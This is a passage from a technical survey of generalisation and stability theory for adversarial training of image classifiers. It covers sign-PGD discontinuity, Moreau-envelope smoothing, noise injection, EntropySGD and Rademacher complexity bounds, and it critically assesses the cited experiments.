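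Convexity helps less than it does for the exact maximum. It makes the same-input step non-expansive, which removes the $\alpha\beta$ term, but the factor $1 + \alpha L_z q$ still compounds. A simple example shows that convexity alone does not remove this factor. Take $g = \theta x'$ with $x = 0$, and let the attack return $-k\theta$, cut off at the edge of the permitted range. The gradient of $g$ in $\theta$ is then $-k\theta$, and a step multiplies the distance between two nearby runs by $1 + \alpha k$. With an attack that returns $+k\theta$, which has the same expansiveness, a step multiplies the distance by $1 - \alpha k$.

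The attack lowers the loss in the first case and raises it in the second. Expansiveness measures how fast the attacked input moves, not whether the movement brings the runs closer together. For the exact maximum of a convex loss, the convexity of $h$ guarantees that the movement brings them closer, which is why strong concavity gives a bound that grows only linearly in $T$. Tian and Mao's theorem has to allow for bad attacks because it covers them as well as good ones.

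If $g$ is also $\mu$-strongly convex in $\theta$, the contraction can outweigh the movement of the input. When $qL_z < \mu/2$, Tian and Mao bound the parameter distance for any number of steps by

$$\frac{4L}{n(\mu - 2qL_z)}.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ and $L_z = 1$, the expansiveness must be below $0.05$. An attack with $q = 0.01$ meets this condition, and the bound is then $0.001$.

### How the sign function breaks continuity

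PGD repeats one simple operation, so its expansiveness follows from that of a single step. Suppose the attack applies a function $G$ to each coordinate of the input gradient before it takes a step of size $s$, and that $G$ is $a$-Lipschitz. If the parameters change by $\delta$, the input gradient changes by at most $L_z\delta$ and one attack step moves the result by at most $s\,a\,L_z\,\delta$. Any difference left over from earlier attack steps grows by a factor of at most $1 + s\,a\,\beta_x$, and the projection back to the permitted range never increases it. After $K$ steps,

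$$q \le s\,a\,L_z\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}(1 + s\,a\,\beta_x)^i.$$

If $G$ leaves the gradient unchanged, then $a = 1$, and ten steps of size $2/255$ with $L_z = \beta_x = 1$ give an expansiveness of about $0.08$. For the penalised loss of Sinha and colleagues, gradient ascent with a small enough step does better still, because strong concavity shrinks the differences left from earlier steps instead of enlarging them. $q$ then stays below $L_z/\lambda$ for any number of attack steps, so an attack that stops early is as continuous as the exact one.

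Standard PGD takes $G$ to be the sign function, for which no finite $a$ works. In the logistic example, changing $\theta$ from $-0.0001$ to $0.0001$ moves the end point of PGD from $1.1$ to $0.9$, which is 1,000 times as far. On an image with $d$ colour values, every coordinate of the input gradient could change sign at once. The attacked input would then move by up to $2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ in Euclidean length, which is about $3.5$ for CIFAR-10 at a radius of $8/255$.

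The threshold $r$ in the definition of expansiveness handles such jumps. For parameters more than $r$ apart, the ratio cannot exceed $2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}/r$, which is finite. Tian and Mao set $r$ for the training attack to the smallest nonzero distance between the two runs, and call this possibly overly pessimistic. If that distance is $0.001$, the expansiveness may be as high as 3,500. In the reference setting with $L_z = 1$, the distance could then grow by a factor of about 36 at each shared step, and the convex bound exceeds 1 after six steps. The theorem does not rule out the smallest distance shrinking as $n$ grows, so the $1/n$ rate is not guaranteed when the network is trained with sign-PGD.

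### The constant left by a discontinuous evaluation attack

When sign-PGD is the evaluation attack, the bound keeps a constant. Tian and Mao split the runs by their final distance. If it is at least $r$, expansiveness limits how far apart the attacked inputs are. If it is less, they allow the full $2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. They then let $r$ shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and for large $n$ the bound approaches

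$$2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,L_x\Big(1 - \frac{\text{parameter stability}}{B}\Big),$$

where $B$ is the largest distance possible between the two runs. On CIFAR-10 this is about $3.5L_x$ when parameter stability is small.

Tian and Mao read this as a sign of an intrinsic difficulty, because the term with $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ grows as the algorithm becomes more stable, but they add that the true gap may still vanish. The constant probably comes from the proof. An algorithm that ignores its training data has a parameter stability of zero and a gap of zero, yet the formula gives it the largest value. The proof groups runs with identical parameters with all others less than $r$ apart and allows their attacked inputs to differ, although a deterministic attack returns the same input for the same parameters. This allowance is necessary only for runs whose parameters have separated, and the probability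 of separation is at most $T/n$. That bound is about $0.18$ in the reference setting, rather than 1, and for fixed $T$ it vanishes as $n$ grows.

Once training has passed through the data many times, nearly all pairs of runs have separated and this correction no longer helps. A different argument does. The exact adversarial loss $h$ is $L$-Lipschitz in $\theta$ however far the worst input jumps, because the height of the peak changes slowly even when its position does not. Suppose the evaluation attack always comes within $\tau$ of the maximum loss. Then, for two models at distance $\delta$,

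$$g(\theta; (J(\theta; z), y)) \le h(\theta; z) \le h(\theta'; z) + L\delta \le g(\theta'; (J(\theta'; z), y)) + \tau + L\delta.$$

The jump changes the loss by at most $\tau$, instead of $3.5L_x$. PGD runs from different starting points agree closely, which suggests that $\tau$ is fairly small for a good attack, though nobody can measure it directly. Discontinuity therefore matters little in a strong evaluation attack, but it matters more in the training attack, where it can drive the parameters apart.

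### Replacing the sign function

Tian and Mao tested their explanation by replacing the sign function with $\tanh(\gamma u)$, which rises smoothly from $-1$ to $1$. Its Lipschitz constant is the steepness $\gamma$, and it approaches the sign function as $\gamma$ increases. The table gives the resulting bounds for a convex loss in the reference setting, with ten attack steps of size $2/255$ and $L_z = \beta_x = 1$.

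| Steepness $\gamma$ | Bound on expansiveness | Bound on parameter distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 330 | more than $10^{600}$ |

They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and a wider 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, at a radius of $8/255$, with $\gamma$ between 1 and $10^5$. On CIFAR-10, the gap narrowed as $\gamma$ fell for unaltered images, the softened attack and sign-PGD, and the other datasets showed similar trends. With $\gamma = 10^5$, test error under the training attack began to rise after they cut the step size at epoch 100, as is usual in robust overfitting, but this did not happen with $\gamma = 10$. Training with the raw gradient, without any sign or tanh function, also kept the gap small throughout.

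The softened attacks gave much less protection. Networks trained with a low $\gamma$ or with the raw gradient were still vulnerable to sign-PGD on their own training images. Their gap under sign-PGD was small because they did about equally badly on training and test images. Tian and Mao conclude that the sign function helps to solve the inner maximisation but makes the attack discontinuous.

A simpler explanation is that the softened attacks are weaker. Tian and Mao kept the attack step size at $2/255$ on CIFAR-10 when they removed the sign function. If the input gradient has length 1, ten raw-gradient steps move the image by at most $0.08$ in Euclidean length, less than 5% of the $1.74$ that sign-PGD can reach. For $\tanh(\gamma u)$ the limit is $0.08\gamma$, so lowering $\gamma$ reduces the perturbation size as well as the expansiveness. Xiao and colleagues had found that robust overfitting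 is milder at smaller radii, and a smaller effective radius would also explain the improvement in standard test error. Tian and Mao suggest that the trade-off between robustness and standard accuracy may be a side effect of sign-PGD, but their experiment would support that only if the softened attacks were as strong as sign-PGD. Comparing attacks that raise the training loss equally would separate the two explanations.

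Their second set of experiments has a similar weakness. The sign step is the steepest way to raise the loss when each step is limited in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and other $\ell_p$ norms give other steps. Tian and Mao trained with values of $p$ from 1 to 8. Nearly all attacks with $p$ of at least $1.3$ produced gaps above 30 percentage points, and larger $p$ tended to give larger gaps. There was no robust overfitting at $p = 1$. They prove that the Lipschitz constant of the step direction is at least $1/(b\,d^{1/p})$ when every coordinate of the gradient has size at least $b$. This lower bound increases with $p$, which they think probably explains the trend.

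But expansiveness depends on the product of the Lipschitz constant and the attack's step size, and the experiments used larger steps for smaller $p$ to keep the volume of the allowed steps equal. For CIFAR-10, this product is therefore only about $2.7$ times as large at $p = \infty$ as at $p = 1$. The attack at $p = 1$ is also discontinuous. Each step changes only the colour value with the largest gradient, so it switches to a different value when another gradient becomes the largest. Ten steps can alter at most ten of the 3,072 values, which makes the attack very weak. This discontinuous but weak attack did not cause robust overfitting, which fits an explanation based on attack strength better than one based on continuity.

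The bounds are also too large to predict what the experiments found. Tian and Mao started training with a step size of $0.1$. With $\gamma = 10$ and the constants in the table, even the convex bound would exceed $10^{1{,}800}$ by epoch 100, although the test error did not rise in this setting. Their experiments do show that changing how the attack computes its steps can remove robust overfitting without changing the nominal radius. A bound that depends only on $\varepsilon$ cannot describe this effect.

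A small robust generalisation gap does not guarantee a low robust loss. Standard training is adversarial training with an attack that leaves every input unchanged, so its expansiveness is zero. For a smooth convex $g$, the parameters therefore have the stability that Hardt and colleagues proved. Because $h$ is $L$-Lipschitz, the robust generalisation gap is at most $0.004$ in the reference setting, but the robust loss may still be high on both training and test data.

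### Updating the input and the parameters together

An attack can also change continuously because it takes only one small step at a time. In simultaneous gradient descent ascent, each iteration adjusts the parameters to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it, starting from their previous values, so the perturbation does not jump to a new maximum when the parameters change. Farnia and Ozdaglar treat the two as a single set of variables with a smooth update, so their proof needs no concavity. If both step sizes are at most $1/t$ and the other constants are 1, their bound on the robust gap in the reference setting is $0.0057$, the same as for standard training on a smooth non-convex loss. They give no bound for GDmax under these conditions, since its maximum need not be smooth.

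The theorem covers a version of adversarial training that carries a single perturbation from one example to the next, whereas people usually run a separate search for every image. The comparison is also between upper bounds, and the actual generalisation gaps need not follow the same order.

Farnia and Ozdaglar trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces, using either one or a hundred maximisation steps per minimisation step. With one step, the training and test losses stayed close, but with a hundred, they moved apart between iterations 30,000 and 60,000. The learning rate for the maximisation was also five times as high with a hundred steps, so the number of steps was not the only difference. GANs also differ from adversarial training in having no fixed perturbation radius.

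Simultaneous updates can be unstable too. On the loss $g = \theta x'$, descent in $\theta$ and ascent in $x'$ make the pair spiral outwards, and every iteration with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance between two runs by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$. The distance therefore grows exponentially, although with $\alpha = 0.01$ it grows by a factor of only $1.6$ over 10,000 steps. In a 50-dimensional version with 1,000 training examples and a step size of $0.02$, Farnia and Ozdaglar saw the distance grow exponentially for about 15,000 iterations, until the variables reached the limits set for them.

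Free adversarial training updates an image classifier and the perturbation simultaneously, using one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the parameters and the input. It repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. Zhang, Wang and Arora report that Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) studied adversarial examples made with a single gradient step and showed that this form of training is more stable. The expansiveness calculation is consistent with this result, since one raw-gradient step of size $s$ has an expansiveness of at most $sL_z$, and each further step adds to it. If the algorithm takes the sign of the gradient, as attacks under $\ell_\infty$ usually do, even a single step is discontinuous, though the jump in each pixel value is at most $2s$.

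## Smoothing the adversarial loss

Another approach keeps the attack as it is and trains on a smoothed version of the adversarial loss $h$, so there is no need to assume that the attack changes continuously. The smoothed loss is smooth in the parameters by construction, and the stability proof of Hardt and colleagues applies again with small changes. Training usually takes more computation, because each step on the smoothed loss requires solving another problem or drawing samples.

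### The Moreau envelope

For a function $f$ of the parameters and a penalty weight $p > 0$, the Moreau envelope is

$$M(u) = \min_\theta\Big[f(\theta) + \frac{p}{2}\|\theta - u\|^2\Big].$$

The minimum balances a low value of $f$ against the distance from the centre $u$. Write $\theta(u)$ for the minimiser. If $f$ is the absolute value, then $\theta(u) = 0$ whenever $|u| \le 1/p$, and otherwise $\theta(u)$ lies $1/p$ closer to zero than $u$ does. Substituting these gives

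$$M(u) = \begin{cases} p\,u^2/2 & \text{if } |u| \le 1/p, \\ |u| - 1/(2p) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which is the absolute value with a parabola in place of the corner. An attack on a $\lambda$-strongly concave loss produced the same function earlier, with $\lambda = 1/p$. There the rounding came from a restriction on the attacker, and here it comes from letting the parameters move.

When $f$ is convex, the penalty makes the bracket strongly convex, so the minimiser is unique. Danskin's theorem holds for minima as well as maxima, so $M$ has the gradient $p\,(u - \theta(u))$ everywhere. To see that this gradient cannot jump, take two centres $u_1$ and $u_2$, and let

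$$b = \theta(u_1) - \theta(u_2), \qquad a = (u_1 - u_2) - b.$$

At each minimiser the pull of the penalty balances a subgradient of $f$, so $p\,(u_i - \theta(u_i))$ is a subgradient of $f$ at $\theta(u_i)$. Convexity then gives $\langle a, b\rangle \ge 0$, and therefore

$$\|u_1 - u_2\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + 2\langle a, b\rangle + \|b\|^2 \ge \|a\|^2.$$

The gradient of $M$ changes by $p\|a\|$, which is at most $p\|u_1 - u_2\|$. So $M$ is $p$-smooth however many kinks $f$ has.

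The envelope also has the same global minimisers as $f$. It never falls below the minimum of $f$, and choosing $\theta = u$ shows that it never exceeds $f(u)$, so it attains the same minimum at every minimiser of $f$. Conversely, if $M(u)$ equals that minimum, the penalty must be zero, so $\theta(u) = u$ and $u$ minimises $f$. If $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz, the envelope is at most $L^2/(2p)$ below it.

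In the earlier example, a gradient step of size $0.01$ on $|\theta|$ moved two runs at $\pm 0.001$ from $0.002$ apart to $0.018$ apart. On the envelope with $p = 10$, the same step multiplies each position by $0.9$, so the distance shrinks from $0.002$ to $0.0018$.

### Two problems in place of one

In their 2024 paper on uniformly stable algorithms, Xiao and colleagues apply the envelope to $\hat h_S$, the average adversarial loss on the training set $S$. This turns minimising $\hat h_S$ into two nested problems, each with one of the two properties that can make training stable. The inner problem finds $\theta_S(u)$ for a fixed centre $u$, and is strongly convex but non-smooth. The outer problem moves $u$ to lower the envelope, and is smooth but not strongly convex.

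Suppose first that $g$, and so $h$, is convex in $\theta$. For a fixed $u$, the inner problems on $S$ and $S'$ differ in one of $n$ terms, so their subgradients differ by at most $2L/n$. At $\theta_{S'}(u)$, the problem on $S$ therefore has a subgradient no longer than $2L/n$, and $p$-strong convexity puts its minimiser within

$$\|\theta_S(u) - \theta_{S'}(u)\| \le \frac{2L}{np}.$$

This compares two minimisers rather than two runs of SGD, so how often the gradient jumps during training does not matter.

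For the outer problem, let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the centres of the two runs. A gradient step on the same envelope is non-expansive for $\alpha \le 2/p$, because the envelope is convex and $p$-smooth. Replacing one example changes the envelope's gradient by $p$ times the change in the inner minimiser, at most $2L/n$. Hence $\delta_{t+1} \le \delta_t + 2\alpha L/n$, and after $T$ outer steps

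$$\text{expected gap} \le \frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}.$$

This is the bound that Hardt and colleagues proved for standard training, without the term in $\varepsilon$ that approximate smoothness adds. But $T$ now counts outer steps, each of which requires solving an inner problem.

### The algorithm and its cost

The algorithm, which Xiao and colleagues call ME-$\mathcal{A}$, works with any first-order method $\mathcal{A}$ for the inner problem. With SGD it runs as follows.

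1. Choose starting values for the parameters $\theta$ and the centre $u$.
2. Hold $u$ fixed and take $N$ SGD steps on $\theta$. Each step attacks the current batch as in ordinary adversarial training and adds $p(\theta - u)$ to the gradient.
3. Move the centre to $(1 - \alpha_t p)\,u + \alpha_t p\,\theta$, where $\alpha_t \le 1/p$ is the outer step size.
4. Go back to step 2 from the current $\theta$ and $u$. After $T$ rounds, return $u$.

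Step 3 is a gradient step on the envelope, with the latest $\theta$ in place of the exact minimiser. If $e$ bounds the distance between the two, the theorem becomes

$$\text{expected gap} \le L\Big(\frac{2L}{n} + 2pe\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

For the second term to match the first, $e$ must be about $L/(pn)$. On a strongly convex loss with kinks, the distance between SGD's iterate and the minimiser shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ steps, so the inner problem needs on the order of $n^2$ steps.

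Xiao and colleagues keep the total at that order by taking a constant number of outer steps, with $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt n$ and $p$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. They correctly conclude that the envelope adds no computational overhead. But plain SGD with tiny steps also reaches an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ after about $n^2$ steps, by the bound of Bassily and colleagues, so the theory does not show that the envelope saves any computation for convex losses.

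In practice, the method makes one pass through the data per outer step, which is 391 inner steps on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. At $L = 1$, its convergence rate still allows $2pe$ to be $0.1$ or more after these steps, which is larger than the jump $\eta = 0.063$ that the method was meant to remove.

### Why they smooth the average

An older method, Moreau-Yosida smoothing, takes the envelope of each example's loss and averages the envelopes. Every term is then smooth and convex, so the theorem of Hardt and colleagues applies without a new proof. But each example has its own inner minimiser, so the method has to store a separate network for every example or batch, as Xiao and colleagues point out. They also cite an earlier result that the method needs on the order of $n^{4.5}$ steps to be uniformly stable.

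Smoothing each example's loss separately can also move the minimum of the average loss. Take the loss $|\theta - z|$ with data points 0, 0 and 1. The average loss has its minimum at the median, 0. With $p = 1$, each smoothed loss is a parabola within distance 1 of its data point, so the average of the smoothed losses has its minimum at the mean, $1/3$. Taking the envelope of the average loss instead keeps the minimum at 0.

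Weight decay is also similar to the method, but with the centre fixed at $u = 0$. It pulls the solution towards zero, so it has to stay weak. Moving the centre allows $p$ to be large without changing the minimisers.

### Losses that are not convex

A large $p$ is exactly what a non-convex loss requires. If $g$ is $\beta$-smooth, $h$ is $\beta$-weakly convex, and any $p > \beta$ makes the inner problem strongly convex with constant $p - \beta$. Its minimiser is unique again and moves by at most $2L/(n(p-\beta))$ when one example changes. The envelope is smooth with constant

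$$\beta_M = \max\Big\{p,\ \frac{p\beta}{p - \beta}\Big\},$$

which is $2\beta$ for $p = 2\beta$. It need not be convex, so the outer steps have to shrink as $1/t$, as in the non-convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues. With an exact inner solution and $\alpha_t = c/t$, the expected gap is of order $L^2T^q/n$, where $q = \beta_M c$. For $\beta = L = 1$, $p = 2$ and $\alpha_t = 1/(2t)$, the recursion gives $2T/n$, or $0.008$ after 200 outer steps.

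In the appendix, Xiao and colleagues lower the exponent to $q/(q+1)$ by arguing that the two runs stay identical until SGD draws the replaced example. That argument fails for the outer steps because each inner problem uses the whole training set, so the runs can separate in the first round. The bound with exponent $q$ does not depend on this argument.

### Experiments with the envelope

In a first experiment, Xiao and colleagues used the loss $\|\theta - z\|_1$ on ten-dimensional Gaussian data. They report that as the sample grew from 10 to 100,000 points, the generalisation gap went to zero with their algorithm but not with SGD. The SGD result is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because for this loss the sample average approaches the expected loss at all parameters in a bounded region at once, so the gap must vanish whichever algorithm is used. The gap that remained with SGD is probably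 due to how they measured it.

They then trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a radius of $8/255$, with the same step-size schedule as in the main experiment of Rice and colleagues. Robust test accuracy declined from around epoch 100 under SGD, as usual, but not under the envelope method. They show this only as curves, without figures for the best and last checkpoints. To measure final accuracy, they tested a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. They used both the adversarial loss and TRADES, a related loss that penalises the largest change an attack can make to the network's output. In some runs they added images with machine-generated labels.

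| Training method | Adversarial loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80% | 51.91% |
| Envelope method | 51.66% | 55.23% |
| SGD, extra data | 58.41% | 59.45% |
| Envelope method, extra data | 59.14% | 62.76% |

The envelope adds less than one point for the adversarial loss and just over three for TRADES. Rice and colleagues found a drop of about eight points between the best checkpoint and the end of training. The SGD baseline here had therefore probably stopped near its best point, and early stopping already provides most of the benefit.

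Extra data adds about 7.5 points with or without the envelope. Xiao and colleagues take this as support for splitting the robust gap into a part caused by non-smoothness, which the envelope removes, and a part that only more data can reduce. But the gains from any two unrelated improvements would add up in the same way.

Their ablations help more in finding the cause. If $p$ tends to zero while $\alpha_t p$ stays fixed, the penalty disappears and step 3 just averages the parameters over training. That is stochastic weight averaging, which for a non-smooth loss has no such stability guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with TRADES, weight averaging reached a robust accuracy of 63.17%. Values of $p$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$ gave between 62.40% and 63.86%, with no trend. The amount of averaging, in contrast, mattered a great deal:

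| Weight on the old centre in step 3 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (no averaging) | 56.86% |
| 0.5 | 58.34% |
| 0.9 | 62.57% |
| 0.995 | 63.17% |

The theory requires $p > \beta$ for the inner problem to be strongly convex, which gives a reason to expect a threshold in $p$, but the experiments show none. The largest values of $p$ are also puzzling, because SGD with step size $0.001$ diverges on the penalty alone once $p$ exceeds 2,000. At $p = 10^5$, either the steps were much smaller or the penalty entered the update in some other way. The experiments are good evidence for averaging but weak evidence that smoothness explains its benefit, particularly since averaging only roughly halves the bound in the 2022 analysis by Xiao and colleagues.

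### The envelope for wide networks

Zhang, Wang and Arora use the same envelope for their two-layer networks. Because a large width $m$ makes the loss almost convex, the outer step size can stay constant instead of shrinking as $1/t$. If the inner solution is exact, $\alpha \le 1/p$ and $m \ge H^2B^4(\alpha T)^2$, then up to the difference between $T$ and $T+1$,

$$\delta_T \le \exp\Big(\frac12 + \frac{4HB^2\alpha T}{\sqrt m}\Big)\,\frac{4B\alpha T}{n}.$$

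The bound does not have the $\alpha\sqrt T$ term that appears for plain gradient descent. In the reference setting with $H = B = 1$, it is about $0.7$ at a width of 10,000 and $0.02$ at a width of one million. The bound for plain gradient descent is about 9 at a width of 10,000.

An inexact inner solution brings back a term that does not shrink with $n$. Let $\zeta$ be the amount by which the inner objective exceeds its minimum. Strong convexity turns this into a distance of order $\sqrt{\zeta/p}$ from the minimiser, and the gradient of the envelope multiplies that distance by $p$. Over $T$ steps the error adds up to order

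$$\alpha T\sqrt{p\,\zeta}.$$

With $p = 1/\alpha = 100$, this matches $\alpha T/n$ only if $\zeta$ is about $4 \times 10^{-12}$. Zhang, Wang and Arora acknowledge that extra computation is needed, because every outer step solves a min-max problem and every step in solving it needs new adversarial examples.

The better stability does not improve the rate in their guarantee on the robust test loss, which is still $1/\sqrt T$, because $1/p$ must be small to keep the envelope close to the true loss, and the step size cannot exceed $1/p$. With an exact inner solution, however, they can bound the loss at the last step and not just at the best one.

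### Adding noise

Xing and colleagues avoid the inner problem. At each step their algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the parameters and the input, attacks the noisy input, and computes the gradient at the noisy parameters. It then applies that gradient to the original parameters. This adds negligible computation.

They identify two places where kinks arise. In linear regression under an $\ell_2$ attack, the adversarial loss is

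$$h(\theta; z) = \big(|\langle\theta, x\rangle - y| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2,$$

which has a kink at $\theta = 0$ and another wherever the model fits the example exactly. Fitting the training data therefore drives the parameters towards kinks.

Adding the same noise to two nearby runs makes it unlikely that a kink falls between them. In the $|\theta|$ example, with runs at $\pm 0.001$ and noise of standard deviation $0.01$, the kink separates the noisy points in only about 8% of draws, whereas without noise it always does. Averaged over the noise, the slope rises smoothly from $-1$ to $1$ as $\theta$ increases.

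For Gaussian inputs and linear models, and with small enough steps, Xing and colleagues bound the parameter distance, up to constants, by

$$\Big(\sqrt{P} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\alpha\sqrt T + \Big(\Delta + \frac1n + P\Big)\alpha T.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the attack's error in distance, and $P$ is the probability that, despite the noise, the gradient changes faster than a chosen rate. If both are zero, the first term is about $0.004$ in the reference setting, compared with 2 for any Lipschitz loss. The bound holds for most pairs of training sets, but not for the worst pair. More noise lowers $P$ but adds an error, proportional to the noise, to the bound on the training loss.

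To test the effect, Xing and colleagues trained a linear regression with ten features and recorded the change in the batch gradient divided by the change in the parameters. Noise with a standard deviation of $0.02$ lowered the average of this ratio from 179 to 168, and its 99.9th percentile from 323 to 234. However, the ratio is a poor measure of kinks. Each parameter change is the step size, $0.01$, times the previous gradient, so two unrelated gradients of equal length give a ratio of about 141 even when the loss is smooth. Most of the measured value may come from comparing gradients from different batches. Xing and colleagues also report that noise narrowed the gap between training and test performance on CIFAR-10.

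### EntropySGD

Kanai and colleagues smooth the adversarial loss with EntropySGD, a method that Chaudhari and colleagues designed to find flat regions of the standard loss. It minimises

$$-\log\int \exp\Big(-\hat h_S(\theta') - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \theta'\|^2\Big)\,d\theta'.$$

This is a soft version of the Moreau envelope with $p = \gamma$ that replaces the minimum with an integral over nearby parameters. Its gradient is $\gamma$ times the difference between $\theta$ and an average of those parameters, weighted towards low loss. Kanai and colleagues prove that this gradient is Lipschitz on bounded sets for any non-negative loss, with constant $\gamma + \gamma^2 s$, where $s$ is the largest size of the covariance matrix of the nearby parameters. Unlike the envelope, the integral can move the minimiser, because a wide region of fairly low loss can outweigh a narrow region of very low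 loss. In plots with two parameters, the smoothed losses for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks looked almost equally smooth, although the original losses did not.

The algorithm estimates the average by sampling, with 20 or 30 inner iterations per update in the experiments. Its total running time was close to that of SGD. The experiments also included adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts the parameters in a direction that raises the loss before computing the gradient. All the results below use early stopping.

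| Dataset, network and test attack | SGD | EntropySGD | AWP | AWP with EntropySGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.0% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, AutoAttack | 51.9% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, PGD | 53.1% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, PGD | 27.7% | 28.7% | 31.0% | 30.9% |

EntropySGD beats SGD on every row, and on CIFAR-10 its training accuracy is also lower, so the robust gap is smaller. Both methods used early stopping, so the gain doesn't come only from avoiding the late decline. Kanai and colleagues attribute it to smoothness, but the results for AWP suggest another explanation. AWP approximates the maximum of the loss over nearby parameters, and taking that maximum can create new kinks. For example, the largest value of $(\theta + v)^2$ over $|v| \le r$ is $(|\theta| + r)^2$, which has a kink at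 zero. AWP still did about as well as EntropySGD on two rows and better on the other two. AWP and EntropySGD both favour flat regions, which could explain the gains without smoothness.

### Smooth activations

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation makes the standard loss $g$ smooth, but the adversarial loss $h$ still takes a maximum over perturbations. Suppose the score in the earlier logistic example, with $x = y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, passes through swish. Swish is increasing near zero, so for $\theta$ near zero the attacker still chooses $x' = 0.9$ when $\theta$ is positive and $x' = 1.1$ when it is negative. The slope of $h$ therefore jumps from $-0.275$ to $-0.225$ at $\theta = 0$, half the jump without swish. Kanai and colleagues plotted the $\ell_\infty$ adversarial loss of a two-parameter model with swish, and it still had non-smooth regions.

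The envelope theorems for non-convex losses still need a smooth activation, because they rely on the weak convexity of $h$. Where the slope of $h$ jumps downwards, as it can at a ReLU kink, no finite $p$ makes the inner problem convex. The best $\theta$ can then switch abruptly as $u$ moves, which creates a kink in the envelope.

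## Generalisation bounds that do not use smoothness

The stability proofs need smoothness because they follow two training runs step by step. Uniform convergence instead bounds the generalisation gap of every model in a class at once, so the bound holds whichever model the algorithm returns. The kinks in the adversarial loss $h$ are then not a problem, but the maximum over inputs causes a different difficulty.

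### Rademacher complexity

Take the class of all models whose parameters satisfy $\|\theta\| \le R$. Its Rademacher complexity measures how well the losses of these models can match random noise. Toss a coin for each training example to get a sign $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and find the model whose losses line up best with the signs. The complexity is the average result over all coin tosses:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\|\theta\| \le R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\, h(\theta; z_i)\Big].$$

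A class with a single model has complexity zero, because the signs average out. A class that can produce every pattern of 0 and 1 losses on the training set has complexity $\tfrac12$.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, apply a standard theorem to $h$. If $h$ lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every model in the class satisfies

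$$\text{robust gap} \le 2\,\mathrm{Rad}(h) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about $0.022$. The formula contains values of the loss but no gradients, so it doesn't matter whether the gradient jumps.

### Linear classifiers and the dimension of the input

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers a linear classifier's score for the correct label by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1$ on every example. Yin and colleagues assume only that the loss is a bounded, Lipschitz function of this score that never increases as the score rises. They bound the Rademacher complexity of the attacked scores when the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights is at most $R$.

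Since the attack term is the same for every example, the random signs multiply it by their sum, whose average size is at most $\sqrt n$. With $d$ input coordinates, $\|\theta\|_1$ is at most $R\,d^{1-1/p}$. The attack therefore adds at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon R\, d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}$$

to the complexity. Yin and colleagues also prove that the complexity under attack is never below the standard complexity, nor below a fixed fraction of this extra term. Some dependence on the dimension is therefore unavoidable unless $p = 1$, when the factor of $d$ disappears. In their experiments on MNIST, an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights reduced the robust generalisation error, and the gap grew with the dimension of the input.

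For CIFAR-10 images, the extra term is smaller than the formula suggests. With $d = 3{,}072$, $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $p = 2$ and $R = 1$, it is at most $0.0078$. The standard complexity is roughly the typical length of an image divided by $\sqrt n$, or about $0.1$ if a typical colour value is $0.5$. The attack therefore increases the complexity by less than a tenth, because extra pixels lengthen the original image as well as the perturbation.

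The VC dimension, another measure of complexity, is the largest number of examples that a class can label in every possible way. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina and colleagues that an attack does not change the VC dimension of linear classifiers.

### Deep networks

For standard training, theorists often bound a deep network's complexity one layer at a time. Applying a fixed $L$-Lipschitz function to the output on each example multiplies the complexity by at most $L$, so they can remove the loss, then an activation, and so on down to the input.

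Proofs that remove one layer at a time can still remove the loss in the adversarial setting, which leaves the lowest score of the correct label over all permitted inputs. This minimum is taken after all the layers have been applied, so it depends on the network's output at every permitted input, and the worst input changes with the weights of every layer. The last layer therefore no longer acts on the previous layer's output at one fixed input, and the proof cannot go on to remove it.

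For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues replace $h$ with a computable upper bound from earlier work. In this surrogate, the attack lowers the score by an amount that depends only on the weights, as in the linear case. If the first weight matrix has a bounded $\ell_1$ norm, their generalisation bound depends only logarithmically on the dimension. A low surrogate loss guarantees a low adversarial loss, but their result bounds the generalisation gap of the surrogate rather than the robust generalisation gap.

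Covering numbers make it possible to work with $h$ itself. A cover is a finite set of models such that every model in the class is close to one of them. For any two parameter vectors,

$$|h(\theta; z) - h(\theta'; z)| \le \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} |g(\theta; (x', y)) - g(\theta'; (x', y))|,$$

because the attacker can use the best input against one model on the other model too. If two networks have nearly equal losses at every permitted input, their adversarial losses are nearly equal, even when their worst inputs lie at opposite ends of the ball.

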